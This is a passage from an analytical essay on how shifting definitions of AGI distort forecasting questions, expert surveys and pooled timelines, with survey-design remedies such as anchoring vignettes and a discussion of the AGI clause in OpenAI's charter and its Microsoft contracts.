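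A straight line between the last two columns reaches 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. Superforecasters therefore expected Bostrom to agree that AGI exists roughly 17 years after a system passes the tests, and experts expected a gap of roughly 10 years. They may have thought that a system could pass the tests without being AGI, or that Bostrom would be slow to say so. Bostrom was born in 1973 and could die before giving a verdict, so a question like this also needs a rule for that case.

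Forecasters may also find it harder to agree when a question depends on someone's judgment. During the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' forecasts grew by 35% on the question with fixed tests and by 207% on the question that depended on Bostrom's verdict. But these groups had only nine and five members, and superforecasters moved closer together on both questions, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

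Even when a question has fixed criteria, people can respond to an event's name instead of its definition. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely it was that world output would exceed 115% of its previous record in some year. The median AI expert gave a 5% chance of this by 2100. When the institute called the identical event "transformative AI", the same group gave it a 15% chance by 2070. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The label seems to have tripled the probability they gave, even over a shorter period.

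Unnamed judges cause more trouble. LEAP's panel vote at least fixes who the voters are, but Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* would resolve yes only if unspecified "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had been achieved, even though it linked to the Metaculus question. One trader bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. Another refused to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased. The price was 29% at one point, but it's unclear which outcome that probability referred to, because some traders were forecasting test results and others had to forecast experts' opinions.

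Metaculus has also based questions on company announcements. In one, forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved as "no". Such a question is easy to settle, but it measures what a company chooses to say.

### Do narrow tests make dates too early?

A forecasting platform has to define AGI in a way that can be verified, which narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues argue that narrower targets are easier to reach, so dates from forecasting platforms should be earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions.

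The XPT supports this, since the same forecasters expected AI to pass the fixed tests well before Bostrom's verdict. Developers can also train for a published test, and a system that does well on it may do much worse elsewhere. Some people suspect that even Barnett's question is too easy. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question won't deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will decide that by personal judgment, so this check on the precise criteria still relies on a vague concept of AGI.

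But the argument leaves out two things that can make dates late. First, every condition must hold at once. If four conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all four being met would be only 41% (0.8⁴). Real conditions aren't independent, because better models tend to improve at everything, but the date still depends on the last one to be met.

The questions also require a system to demonstrate each ability in a prescribed way. A machine that could do every task better than human workers could certainly explore 24 rooms of an Atari game. It might still fail to meet the weak question's criteria because its training data included too many SAT exams or because nobody had organized the right kind of Turing test. Backdating helps only if someone eventually tests that system. If its developers retire it first, the question will resolve to a later model's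 date.

The direction of the bias depends on the test. A benchmark that companies compete on and report at every launch will probably give an early date for AGI, while one they have no reason to run can give a late date. The weak question includes both kinds of benchmark. Its conditions were well short of general intelligence when the site wrote them, and six years later its date depended on details that have little to do with intelligence.

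### The case for fixed criteria

Despite these faults, fixed criteria make it possible to compare forecasts over time, which the surveys mostly don't. Sarma and colleagues put the 2020 median for Barnett's question at about 2070. By October 2026, the median was 2030. Apart from the apparent change to the knowledge test, the target stayed the same, so a new definition can't explain the 40-year shift. New forecasters joining the site could still explain part of it.

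Fixed test criteria also prevent some arguments. A comment on the essay *Broad Timelines* argues against milestones such as the point at which AI "could take over from humanity", because people would dispute for years whether AI had reached it, as they already do with AGI. With a fixed test, any remaining dispute is about something specific, such as whether the judges of a Turing test were well enough informed.

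Most importantly, fixed criteria make it possible to show that a forecast was wrong. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about the original version of François Chollet's reasoning test. The median forecast was July 2026 and the early quartile was June 2025, but Metaculus resolved the question as December 20, 2024, about a year and a half before the median. Only four people had forecast, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but nobody could have calculated the error for a question about "human-level AI".

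Forecasting benchmark results accurately doesn't show that someone's AGI date is right. When Epoch AI scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can also agree on every benchmark and still differ by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of real ability. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

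## How shifts of meaning bias a combined forecast

A survey or tracker publishes one date that combines forecasts from many people, who may not all have the same event in mind. How far a shift in meaning can move that date depends on how far apart the meanings are and how many people hold each one.

### Changed beliefs and changed meanings

Grace and colleagues combine forecasts by averaging everyone's probability curves. Suppose their respondents understand a question in several ways, and a share w_d of them has meaning d in mind. On average, those people give a probability F_d(y) that the event will have happened by year y. The combined forecast is a weighted average:

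F(y) = Σ w_d × F_d(y)

Between two surveys, both the curves and the shares can change. The change in the combined forecast splits exactly into two parts:

ΔF(y) = Σ avg(w_d) × ΔF_d(y) + Σ avg(F_d(y)) × Δw_d

Here Δ is the second survey's value minus the first's, and avg is the average of the two. The first sum measures changed beliefs, that is, how far people with each meaning moved their forecasts. The second measures changed meanings, a composition effect that can arise because the same people reinterpret the question or because different people answer it.

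An invented example shows how large the second part can get. Suppose some respondents use a weak definition of AGI, and each spreads their probability evenly over 2028–2048. The others use a strong definition and spread theirs evenly over 2040–2100. The rows below differ only in the share of respondents using each definition.

| Share with the weak definition | Combined 10% date | Combined median date | Median of individual medians |
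|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2035 | 2057 | 2070 |
| 50% | 2032 | 2046 | anywhere from 2038 to 2070 |
| 70% | 2031 | 2042 | 2038 |

If the weak share rises from 30% to 70%, the combined median moves 15 years earlier, even though nobody's forecast for either event has changed. A journalist would report that experts had sharply shortened their timelines.

The first 20 points of that rise move the median by 11 years and the next 20 by only four, because the combined curve is flatter around 2057 than around 2042. Around 2057, the forecasts based on the weak definition have levelled off and the combined curve climbs by only 1.2 percentage points a year, so a small change in the shares moves the median a long way. Around 2042, it climbs by 4 points a year. The 10% date hardly changes across the rows.

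The pooling method also affects the result. Müller and Bostrom took the median of respondents' own 50% dates. In this example those dates are 2038 and 2070, so the median would jump by 32 years as the share of respondents using the weak definition passed one half. Real respondents with the same definition also disagree, which would smooth out the jump, but averaging the curves is still safer when people may have different events in mind.

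Even the average can be a forecast that nobody holds. In the middle row, people with the weak definition think AGI is 90% likely by 2046 and people with the strong one think it is 10% likely, but the published forecast would be 50%.

### Which way the bias runs

People often adopt a stricter definition of AGI after a success, which makes the combined date later. Suppose half of the respondents start with the weak definition. Rapid progress then persuades everyone to move their dates two years earlier, but it also convinces some that the weak definition was never really AGI, so its share falls to 30%. The combined probability for 2046 drops from 50% to 39%, because the changed definitions subtract 17 points while the earlier dates add only 6. The median moves from 2046 to 2055, even though everyone now expects AI to progress faster.

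Companies can make the forecast date earlier by using "AGI" to mean something easier. If a company's announcement, or a label like Forrester's first-stage AGI, raised the weak share from 50% to 70%, the median in the example would move from 2046 to 2042. This shift is smaller than the one caused by a 20-point drop in the weak share, though it could be larger with other curves.

Leaving out people who think AGI is already here also biases the combined forecast, making it later. Suppose that a fifth of respondents think so and the rest are split evenly between the two definitions. The combined median is 2042 if the first group's answers count and 2046 if they don't. A survey can easily lose such answers. For example, the type of curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's answers gives no probability to the present day, so it can't represent someone who thinks the event has happened.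 This probably made little difference to their HLMI question in 2023, but after the launch of GPT-6 Astra some people would presumably answer a question about "AGI" with zero years. A survey could reasonably exclude people who use a different definition, but it should do so whatever date they gave. Leaving out people who answer "never", as Müller and Bostrom did, makes the combined date earlier.

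When pooled forecasts were about different events from the start, the bias can go in either direction. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of "transformative and/or general" AI made by very different methods. The median was 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety's AGI forecast, 2052 for Cotra's model of transformative AI, and after 2100 for a model by Davidson that relies on outside comparisons instead of the details of AI development. Averaging these would mix two kinds of event and three kinds of method. Adding another AGI forecast from a group like Samotsvety would make the average earlier even if the forecast contained no new information about AI.

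FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) is the most useful recent collection for tracking individual forecasters. It charts 15 forecasters, including FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community, who have each published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. FutureSearch's definition is that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it also included forecasters whose definitions seemed close enough to be informative. It rounds the date of each forecast to one of four points in time, so a "late 2025" forecast may be from January 2026.

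According to FutureSearch, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

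The stretched definition distorts this chart less than it would distort an average. If a forecaster uses a harder definition than the common one, both of their dates will be too late for the chart, but the direction of change between them will still be right. The chart is therefore better evidence of which way these people updated than of when AI will automate cognitive labor. If a forecaster changed definitions between forecasts, as Kokotajlo did in his earlier record, even the direction can be wrong. The forecasters are also not a random sample, since FutureSearch prefers people it thinks have the best track records.

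### Turning old predictions into dates

The problem is worse for predictions that were not answers to a common question. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included an estimate of when it would arrive. To compare these estimates, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date for "human-level AI". He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median estimate when a prediction reported the views of several experts.

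Some predictions were about a different event, such as partial AI or superintelligence. If the predictor gave no other date, Armstrong used that one without adjusting it. He reasoned that the list had few such predictions, and that about as many concerned AI below human level as above it, so the errors should roughly cancel. That is reasonable for the average over the whole list. But if the balance between the two kinds changed over time, that would look like a change in experts' expectations, which is the second sum in the formula.

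Some predictions were also ambiguously worded. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive "within thirty years" could mean any time up to 2000, which gives a midpoint of 1985, or it could mean around 2000. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts and used his judgment to decide which was meant.

AI Impacts (2015) recoded the same predictions with a different rule. It recorded the earliest year by which each person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which it implied that AI was more likely not to exist.

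| Version of the dataset | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's coding, original data | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's coding, data edited by AI Impacts | 2030 | 2046 |
| AI Impacts' coding, earliest year more likely than not | 2037 | 2067 |
| AI Impacts' coding, latest year less likely than not | 2033 | 2067 |

Editing the data moved the mean by six years, and changing the coding rule moved it by another 21. The medians moved much less, because a few very distant dates dominate the mean. Neither rule is clearly right. Under Armstrong's rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be recorded as dates 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. Under AI Impacts' own rule, someone who says that AI will obviously exist before 3000 is recorded as predicting it for 3000.

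The dataset also mixes groups whose predictions differ widely. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers who work on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, though AI Impacts found this in only about half of the surveys it compared. AI Impacts suggests that people with surprising views are more likely to volunteer them. A chart that starts with public statements and continues with surveys could therefore show dates getting later even if opinion had not changed.

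Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would have cast doubt on every expert survey. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person reached a prediction, and read the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each counted as both an expert and a non-expert, depending on how they had argued at the time. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake, so the finding doesn't stand.

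### How much of the 2023 shift could be reinterpretation?

The Grace surveys used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so a changed definition can't explain why the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL moved 13 and 48 years earlier. But respondents could still have read it differently, especially after a year in which ChatGPT changed how people talked about AI.

Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift. According to the review *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term dates from 1979, when people rated themselves as *more* dogmatic after a course that was meant to make them less so, even though they said in interviews that it had helped. The course had apparently changed their idea of what dogmatism was. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, describe three forms, each of which could affect a question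 about general AI:

- People change their internal standard. Someone who has used a good chatbot may expect more from a machine before calling its work "better" than a person's.
- They change how much weight they give to different parts of the concept, such as memory or physical skill.
- They redefine the concept itself, for example from a machine that converses to one that works alone for weeks.

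The two shifts in the Grace surveys look very different in years but are about the same size in probability. A straight line between the published 10% and 50% dates puts the 2022 forecast for HLMI at about 33% by 2047, the year the 2023 forecast reached 50%. The same calculation for FAOL also gives 33% by 2116, so each forecast rose by about 17 points. The FAOL date moved much further because its curve is much flatter, as in the top row of the invented example. The 17-point figure is rough because the real curves aren't straight lines.

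The share of respondents who would have had to reinterpret the HLMI question to produce this rise depends on how far apart the readings were. Suppose some respondents pictured typical tasks, while others pictured the hardest occupations, as people asked about FAOL seem to have done. In 2023 the forecasts for 2047 were 50% for HLMI and about 15% for FAOL, a gap of about 35 points. If the two readings of HLMI were that far apart, about half of the respondents would have had to switch from the harder reading to the easier one in little more than a year. If the readings were 80 points apart, as the invented definitions are in 2046, a fifth would have been enough.

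A fifth of the respondents could plausibly have switched, but half is hard to believe. However, the FAOL forecast rose by the same amount, so reinterpretation could explain both changes only if respondents had loosened their readings of two differently worded questions about equally. A simpler explanation is that researchers came to expect faster progress. Counting from 2023, the time remaining fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 141 to 93 for FAOL, about a third in each case.

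New respondents don't seem to be the cause either. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but where Grace and colleagues checked, people who had published in the original two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

The best evidence for caution comes from 32 concrete tasks that both surveys included, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition. These are harder to reinterpret than "every task". Their dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates couldn't have moved by 13 years. But if researchers had cut all their timelines by a third, a task six years away would have moved by two years, so an average change of one year is fairly small.

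That could mean that part of the HLMI shift was reinterpretation, but researchers could also have learned something that the individual tasks don't capture. ChatGPT showed that one system could handle a wide variety of requests, which bears more on whether machines will do everything than on when a robot will fold a shirt. The survey also kept tasks that AI might already have achieved, and the forecast dates for those had little room to move earlier.

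Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts moved earlier across surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power, under several definitions. They take this as a stronger signal than any single forecast because they consider the methods independent. Forecasters read one another's work, so the methods aren't fully independent, but the Metaculus questions at least have written tests that are hard to reinterpret. The move toward earlier dates is therefore mostly real. We don't know how much of the 13 years is real, because neither survey asked people what they took HLMI to mean.

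Forecasters would still disagree even if they all meant the same thing by "general AI." Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Asking the same people again

Asking the same panel the same question repeatedly removes the bias caused by a changing mix of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question to its expert panel for the first time in 2026. The question, from the panel's first wave in summer 2025, was about AI's impact on society by 2040. But panels shrink as people drop out, and results from a few dozen people, like the group Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019, can prove little.

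Panel members can still change what they mean. The researchers who discovered response shift proposed a remedy, the "then-test". After the course, participants rated themselves both as they were now and as they had been before it. They presumably used the same standard for both ratings, so the difference between them should reflect a real change. The difference between the retrospective rating and the one they gave before the course measures the shift in standard.

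An AI panel could ask its members what date they would have given a year ago for AGI as they define it now. Suppose a panelist said 2045 last year, says 2040 now, and answers 2050 to this question. The stated dates moved only five years earlier, but under the current definition the forecast moved ten. The other five years were hidden because the panelist's definition had become harder to meet. However, panelists who know how the past year went may misremember what they expected, and it would be difficult to tell a faulty memory from a change in meaning.

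### Comparing wordings

A survey can also give one wording to a random half of its respondents and another to the rest. The halves should hold the same beliefs on average, so any difference between their answers beyond chance comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023 with a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. They wanted the question's list of examples to include reducing bias in AI, so they gave half the respondents the old list and half the new one. The answers didn't differ significantly, and the researchers combined the halves and continued the series. Nobody seems to have run such a test when the definition of HLMI changed between Müller and Bostrom's survey and the first Grace survey.

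Random assignment in a single year can't detect silent reinterpretation, because both groups of respondents may have reinterpreted the question by then. It would help to repeat the experiment every year, asking half the respondents about "AGI" and half about a closely specified system. A change in the gap between the two groups' answers would suggest that the meaning of "AGI" had shifted.

When a survey has to change its question, it can keep the old one alongside the new one for at least one round to link the two sets of answers. Researchers in other fields face the same problem. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes an attempt to join forty years of Dutch surveys on happiness and life satisfaction. Linking answers this way assumes that the relation between the two questions stays fixed. The Grace surveys can be used to check this assumption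 because they have included questions on both HLMI and FAOL three times.

If the 2023 survey had dropped FAOL, someone might have tried to estimate its date from the HLMI date of 2047. In the 2022 survey, the FAOL date was 104 years after the HLMI date. Adding 104 years to 2047 gives 2151, 35 years later than the 2116 respondents actually gave. Using the ratio between the two waits works much better: FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, which gives a 2023 estimate of about 2113, only three years off. But the same method fails between 2016 and 2022. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, which gives 2125 for the 2022 survey instead of the actual 2164. A conversion between two definitions of general AI therefore needs checking every few years.

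### Anchoring vignettes

None of these methods measures what each person means. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a method that does, at least indirectly. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then asked respondents to use the same scale to rate five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. One of these, Alison, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win. Another, Moses, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

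These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Alison's situation is the same for every respondent, so if two people rate her differently, they must be using the scale differently. The simplest correction is to ignore the words on the scale and record where people place themselves among the vignettes, such as below Moses, level with him, or between him and the next person. Five vignettes give 11 possible positions.

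In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had recently voted their ruling party out in a free election. The correction reversed this ranking. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses.

A survey about AI could describe imaginary systems in place of people:

- System A answers routine emails and fills in forms about as well as a typical office worker, and a person checks its work.
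- System B does any job that a person can do on a laptop as well as the median professional, at lower cost and without supervision.
- System C does every job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than the best people in it.

Respondents would say which of these systems they would call AGI, and then forecast when AGI will arrive. Someone who accepts System B has a weaker definition than someone who accepts only System C, so the answers give the share of respondents using each definition, w_d, which ordinary surveys don't measure. Suppose 30% accept System B in one survey and 50% in the next, and the combined median moves from 2057 to 2046. An analyst can recalculate the second median using the first survey's shares. If the result is 2057, the whole change came from changed definitions. If it is 2052, about five of the 11 years reflect changed beliefs.

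The survey could instead ask when System B will exist, without mentioning AGI. That would give a clearer forecast, but it wouldn't help explain why the dates people give for "AGI" have moved, and those are the dates the public hears.

King and colleagues' method depends on two assumptions. People must apply the same standard to the vignettes as to themselves, and everyone must picture the same situation when they read a vignette. For AI, the first would fail if someone accepted System B as AGI in the vignettes but had System C in mind when choosing a date. The second would fail if a roboticist and a language-model researcher imagined different things by "any job that a person can do on a laptop". In health research these assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested them on older adults in eight countries in Africa and Asia and found that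 neither held between countries, though people within some countries understood the vignettes the same way.

Vignettes have performed poorly at tracking the same people over time, which a timeline survey would need them to do. Topp and colleagues asked 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate the health of 16 imaginary patients, and 93 of them rated the same descriptions again three to six months later. Agreement between a patient's two ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average rating didn't change significantly for 13 of the 16 vignettes, so people's answers mostly fluctuated without moving in any one direction.

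Random fluctuations largely cancel when we estimate what share of people hold each meaning, so they harm a combined forecast less than one might expect. They matter more for the recalculation. If many people land in the wrong group by chance, the groups' forecasts will look more alike than they are, and the correction will be too small.

Vignettes also make a survey longer and more tiring (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*). That is a serious problem when surveying AI researchers, only 15% of whom answered the 2023 survey. To reduce the burden, King and colleagues suggest that a random part of the sample rate the vignettes, or that everyone do so only in some years, while a statistical model estimates the standards of the rest. Even a few hundred respondents a year would give a rough idea of whether the meaning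 of AGI was drifting and in which direction.

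## OpenAI's charter and the AGI clause in its Microsoft contracts

A loose definition of AGI causes more trouble in a contract than in a forecast, because somebody has to decide when AGI has arrived, and the parties may have billions of dollars at stake. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that got close to AGI first, and in 2019 it signed a contract that gave Microsoft rights only to technology short of AGI. Both relied on the charter's standard for AGI, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

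### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise would typically take effect once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details of its help case by case. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

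OpenAI alone decides whether the other project has the right values, how likely it is to succeed and whether it is ahead. OpenAI also has a lot to lose by deciding that the project qualifies, since it would have to give up its own attempt. Even the two-year figure isn't binding, because OpenAI offered it only as an example.

The odds that somebody builds AGI within two years also depend on what AGI means. Based on the Metaculus medians of October 2026, somebody would probably build weakly general AI in that time, but probably not general AI.

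The charter's condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, works badly in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI was worried about. Suppose there is a 75% chance that one of three equally strong rivals will build AGI in that time. If "success" means being first, each rival has only a 25% chance, so none meets the condition. If it means building AGI at all within two years, even after someone else, several rivals might qualify at once, and the charter has no rule for choosing between them. The promise also doesn't apply if OpenAI believes that it is ahead itself.

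An essay summarized in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic's safety culture and methods already make it the kind of project OpenAI promised to help. But the promise applies only if Anthropic is also close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and nobody can check that without choosing a definition of AGI.

OpenAI's descriptions of the promise have become weaker. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions a clause about helping other organizations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", but gives no condition or odds. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. That would address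 the danger of a race differently, since a company can share its products widely without stepping aside for a competitor.

It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn it, and the programmer Simon Willison found that the charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

### How success can undo the definition

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks count as work, AI could stop meeting the charter's definition without becoming worse at anything, because falling prices can shrink its share of the work when value is measured by spending. Suppose an economy has ten tasks and people spend $10 on each. AI outperforms humans at six of them, which make up 60% of the value, so it meets the standard of "most economically valuable work". Competition between AI providers then cuts the price of those six tasks by 90%, while people keep buying the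 same quantities. Spending on the six falls from $60 to $6, and spending on the other four stays at $40. AI now outperforms humans at 6/46, or about 13%, of the work by value.

| Tasks at which AI outperforms humans | Share of value at the old prices | Share after a 90% price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 13% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 29% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

With six tasks, any price fall of more than a third brings the share below half. People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, which would offset part of the effect. But after a 90% fall, they would have to buy about 6.7 times as much for the six tasks to make up half the value again. Demand for software could easily grow that much, though it's hard to imagine people buying that many more tax returns.

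Even if AI needs to cross the halfway mark only once, falling prices can delay when it does. If AI masters all six tasks before any prices change, it crosses the mark with the sixth. If it masters tasks one at a time, and each becomes 90% cheaper before the next, it doesn't cross until the ninth, much later than a count of tasks suggests. Valuing all work at the prices of a stated year would avoid this delay, much as Karnofsky's jobs test fixes the jobs of 2016.

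### The 2019 contract

OpenAI was warning investors about AGI before Microsoft invested. A 2018 term sheet, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play in a "post-AGI world". The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would owe their duties only to the nonprofit.

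In July 2019 OpenAI announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) identifies "some of our pre-AGI technologies", OpenAI's description of what it would license, as the phrase that mattered most later. It implied that AGI itself would stay outside the deal.

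The public could not read the contract until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". The contract therefore seems to require a single system that outperforms humans at most work, which is harder than building a collection of specialized systems that do so together, as the charter might allow.

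The terms changed several times after that:

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | one system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | systems able to generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI, within the profit test | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
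| October 2025 | a contractual definition that the announcement left out | OpenAI, then an expert panel | exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research |
| February 2026 | same | same | same |
| April 2026 | apparently irrelevant | nobody | nothing in the published terms |

According to OpenAI's description of its structure, the nonprofit's board decided whether AGI had been reached. This made sense because directors without a duty to investors could keep an extremely powerful technology from becoming any investor's property. But the board also controlled the company that would get the rights back, so OpenAI gained if AGI arrived early and Microsoft gained if it arrived late. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw OpenAI's power to decide as possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept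 and contract*, a column from early 2026, suggests the clause was probably an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed far away.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion.

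Summaries of the report disagree about whether the profit test replaced the old definition of AGI or was added to it. Willison took it as a replacement, which means a lucrative system with narrow abilities could count as AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an extra condition, which would rule out such a system because it would still have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

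Either version of the test delayed the point at which AGI would count as achieved, which favored Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. The test also limited OpenAI's discretion, since its board could no longer declare AGI just by pointing to an impressive model.

The test makes more sense as a repayment condition than as a definition of AGI. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and Microsoft's rights would last until the technology could generate enough profit to pay those returns in full. Investors often ask for similar terms, but calling the result AGI is a problem because profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do.

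The same system can earn very different profits depending on competition. Suppose it does 10 billion hours of useful work a year and costs $2 an hour to run. With no serious rival, OpenAI charges $12 an hour and makes a profit of $100 billion in the first year. If a competitor has an equally good system and the price is $3, OpenAI makes $10 billion a year and needs a decade to reach the same total. If more competitors push the price down to $2, OpenAI makes no profit and never reaches it.

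The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have argued that a system qualified if it could earn $100 billion under favorable conditions. The companies would then have had to agree on assumptions about a hypothetical market, including how many competitors the system would face and what they would charge.

OpenAI's own choices could move the date too. Its 2018 term sheet left it "free to re-invest any or all of our cash flow", and spending on research or data centers reduces short-term profit. A new deal with investors could also change the cap on returns, which would redefine AGI even if the deal didn't mention AI. Musk alleged that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its profit caps, according to the Daily Journal.

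### The expert panel

The companies changed the terms again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its for-profit business. Under the new terms, which both companies published in identical lists (Microsoft, 2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) presents the panel as the successor to the $100 billion threshold.

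This protected Microsoft against an early declaration but not a late one, because under the published terms the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, those terms described no way for Microsoft or the panel to start a review. Microsoft had little reason to want a review, though, because it still gained most from a late declaration.

The new terms also made AGI matter less. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would end three things:

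- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusive right to offer the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end after 2030 in any case

The payments were about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to the Reuters column. On revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $10 billion. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for each dollar that OpenAI kept instead of paying, Microsoft's stake would have gained roughly 27 cents, leaving a net loss of about 73 cents.

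At least one term may have given Microsoft a reason to want AGI declared earlier. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before that declaration, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. Those limits were well above what developers used for leading models at the time, so they probably mattered much less than the revenue.

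Neither company explained who would sit on the panel. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* asked how the companies would choose the experts, and OpenAI declined to give details. The Decoder noted that no criteria had been published either. The Forecasting Research Institute also lets a panel decide whether AGI exists, but its members will apply a published definition.

The two chief executives publicly used very different standards for AGI. The Reuters column reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", although people barely noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10%. The payments might already have been due to stop under Altman's standard but could have continued for many years under Nadella's. Both men may have meant what they said, though their standards also suited their companies.

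Altman's remark evidently didn't count as a formal declaration. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had changed (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't include the definition. OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors, the same day, so the statement was probably meant to reassure people that Microsoft's rights were safe. It referred readers to the October 2025 terms, so it meant that nothing had changed since then, not since 2019.

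### Removing the trigger

The Reuters column called a contractual dispute almost inevitable and compared the clause with triggers in other industries. Catastrophe bonds pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms in early bonds led to bitter fights, including a five-year legal battle over a 2008 storm, so the industry moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

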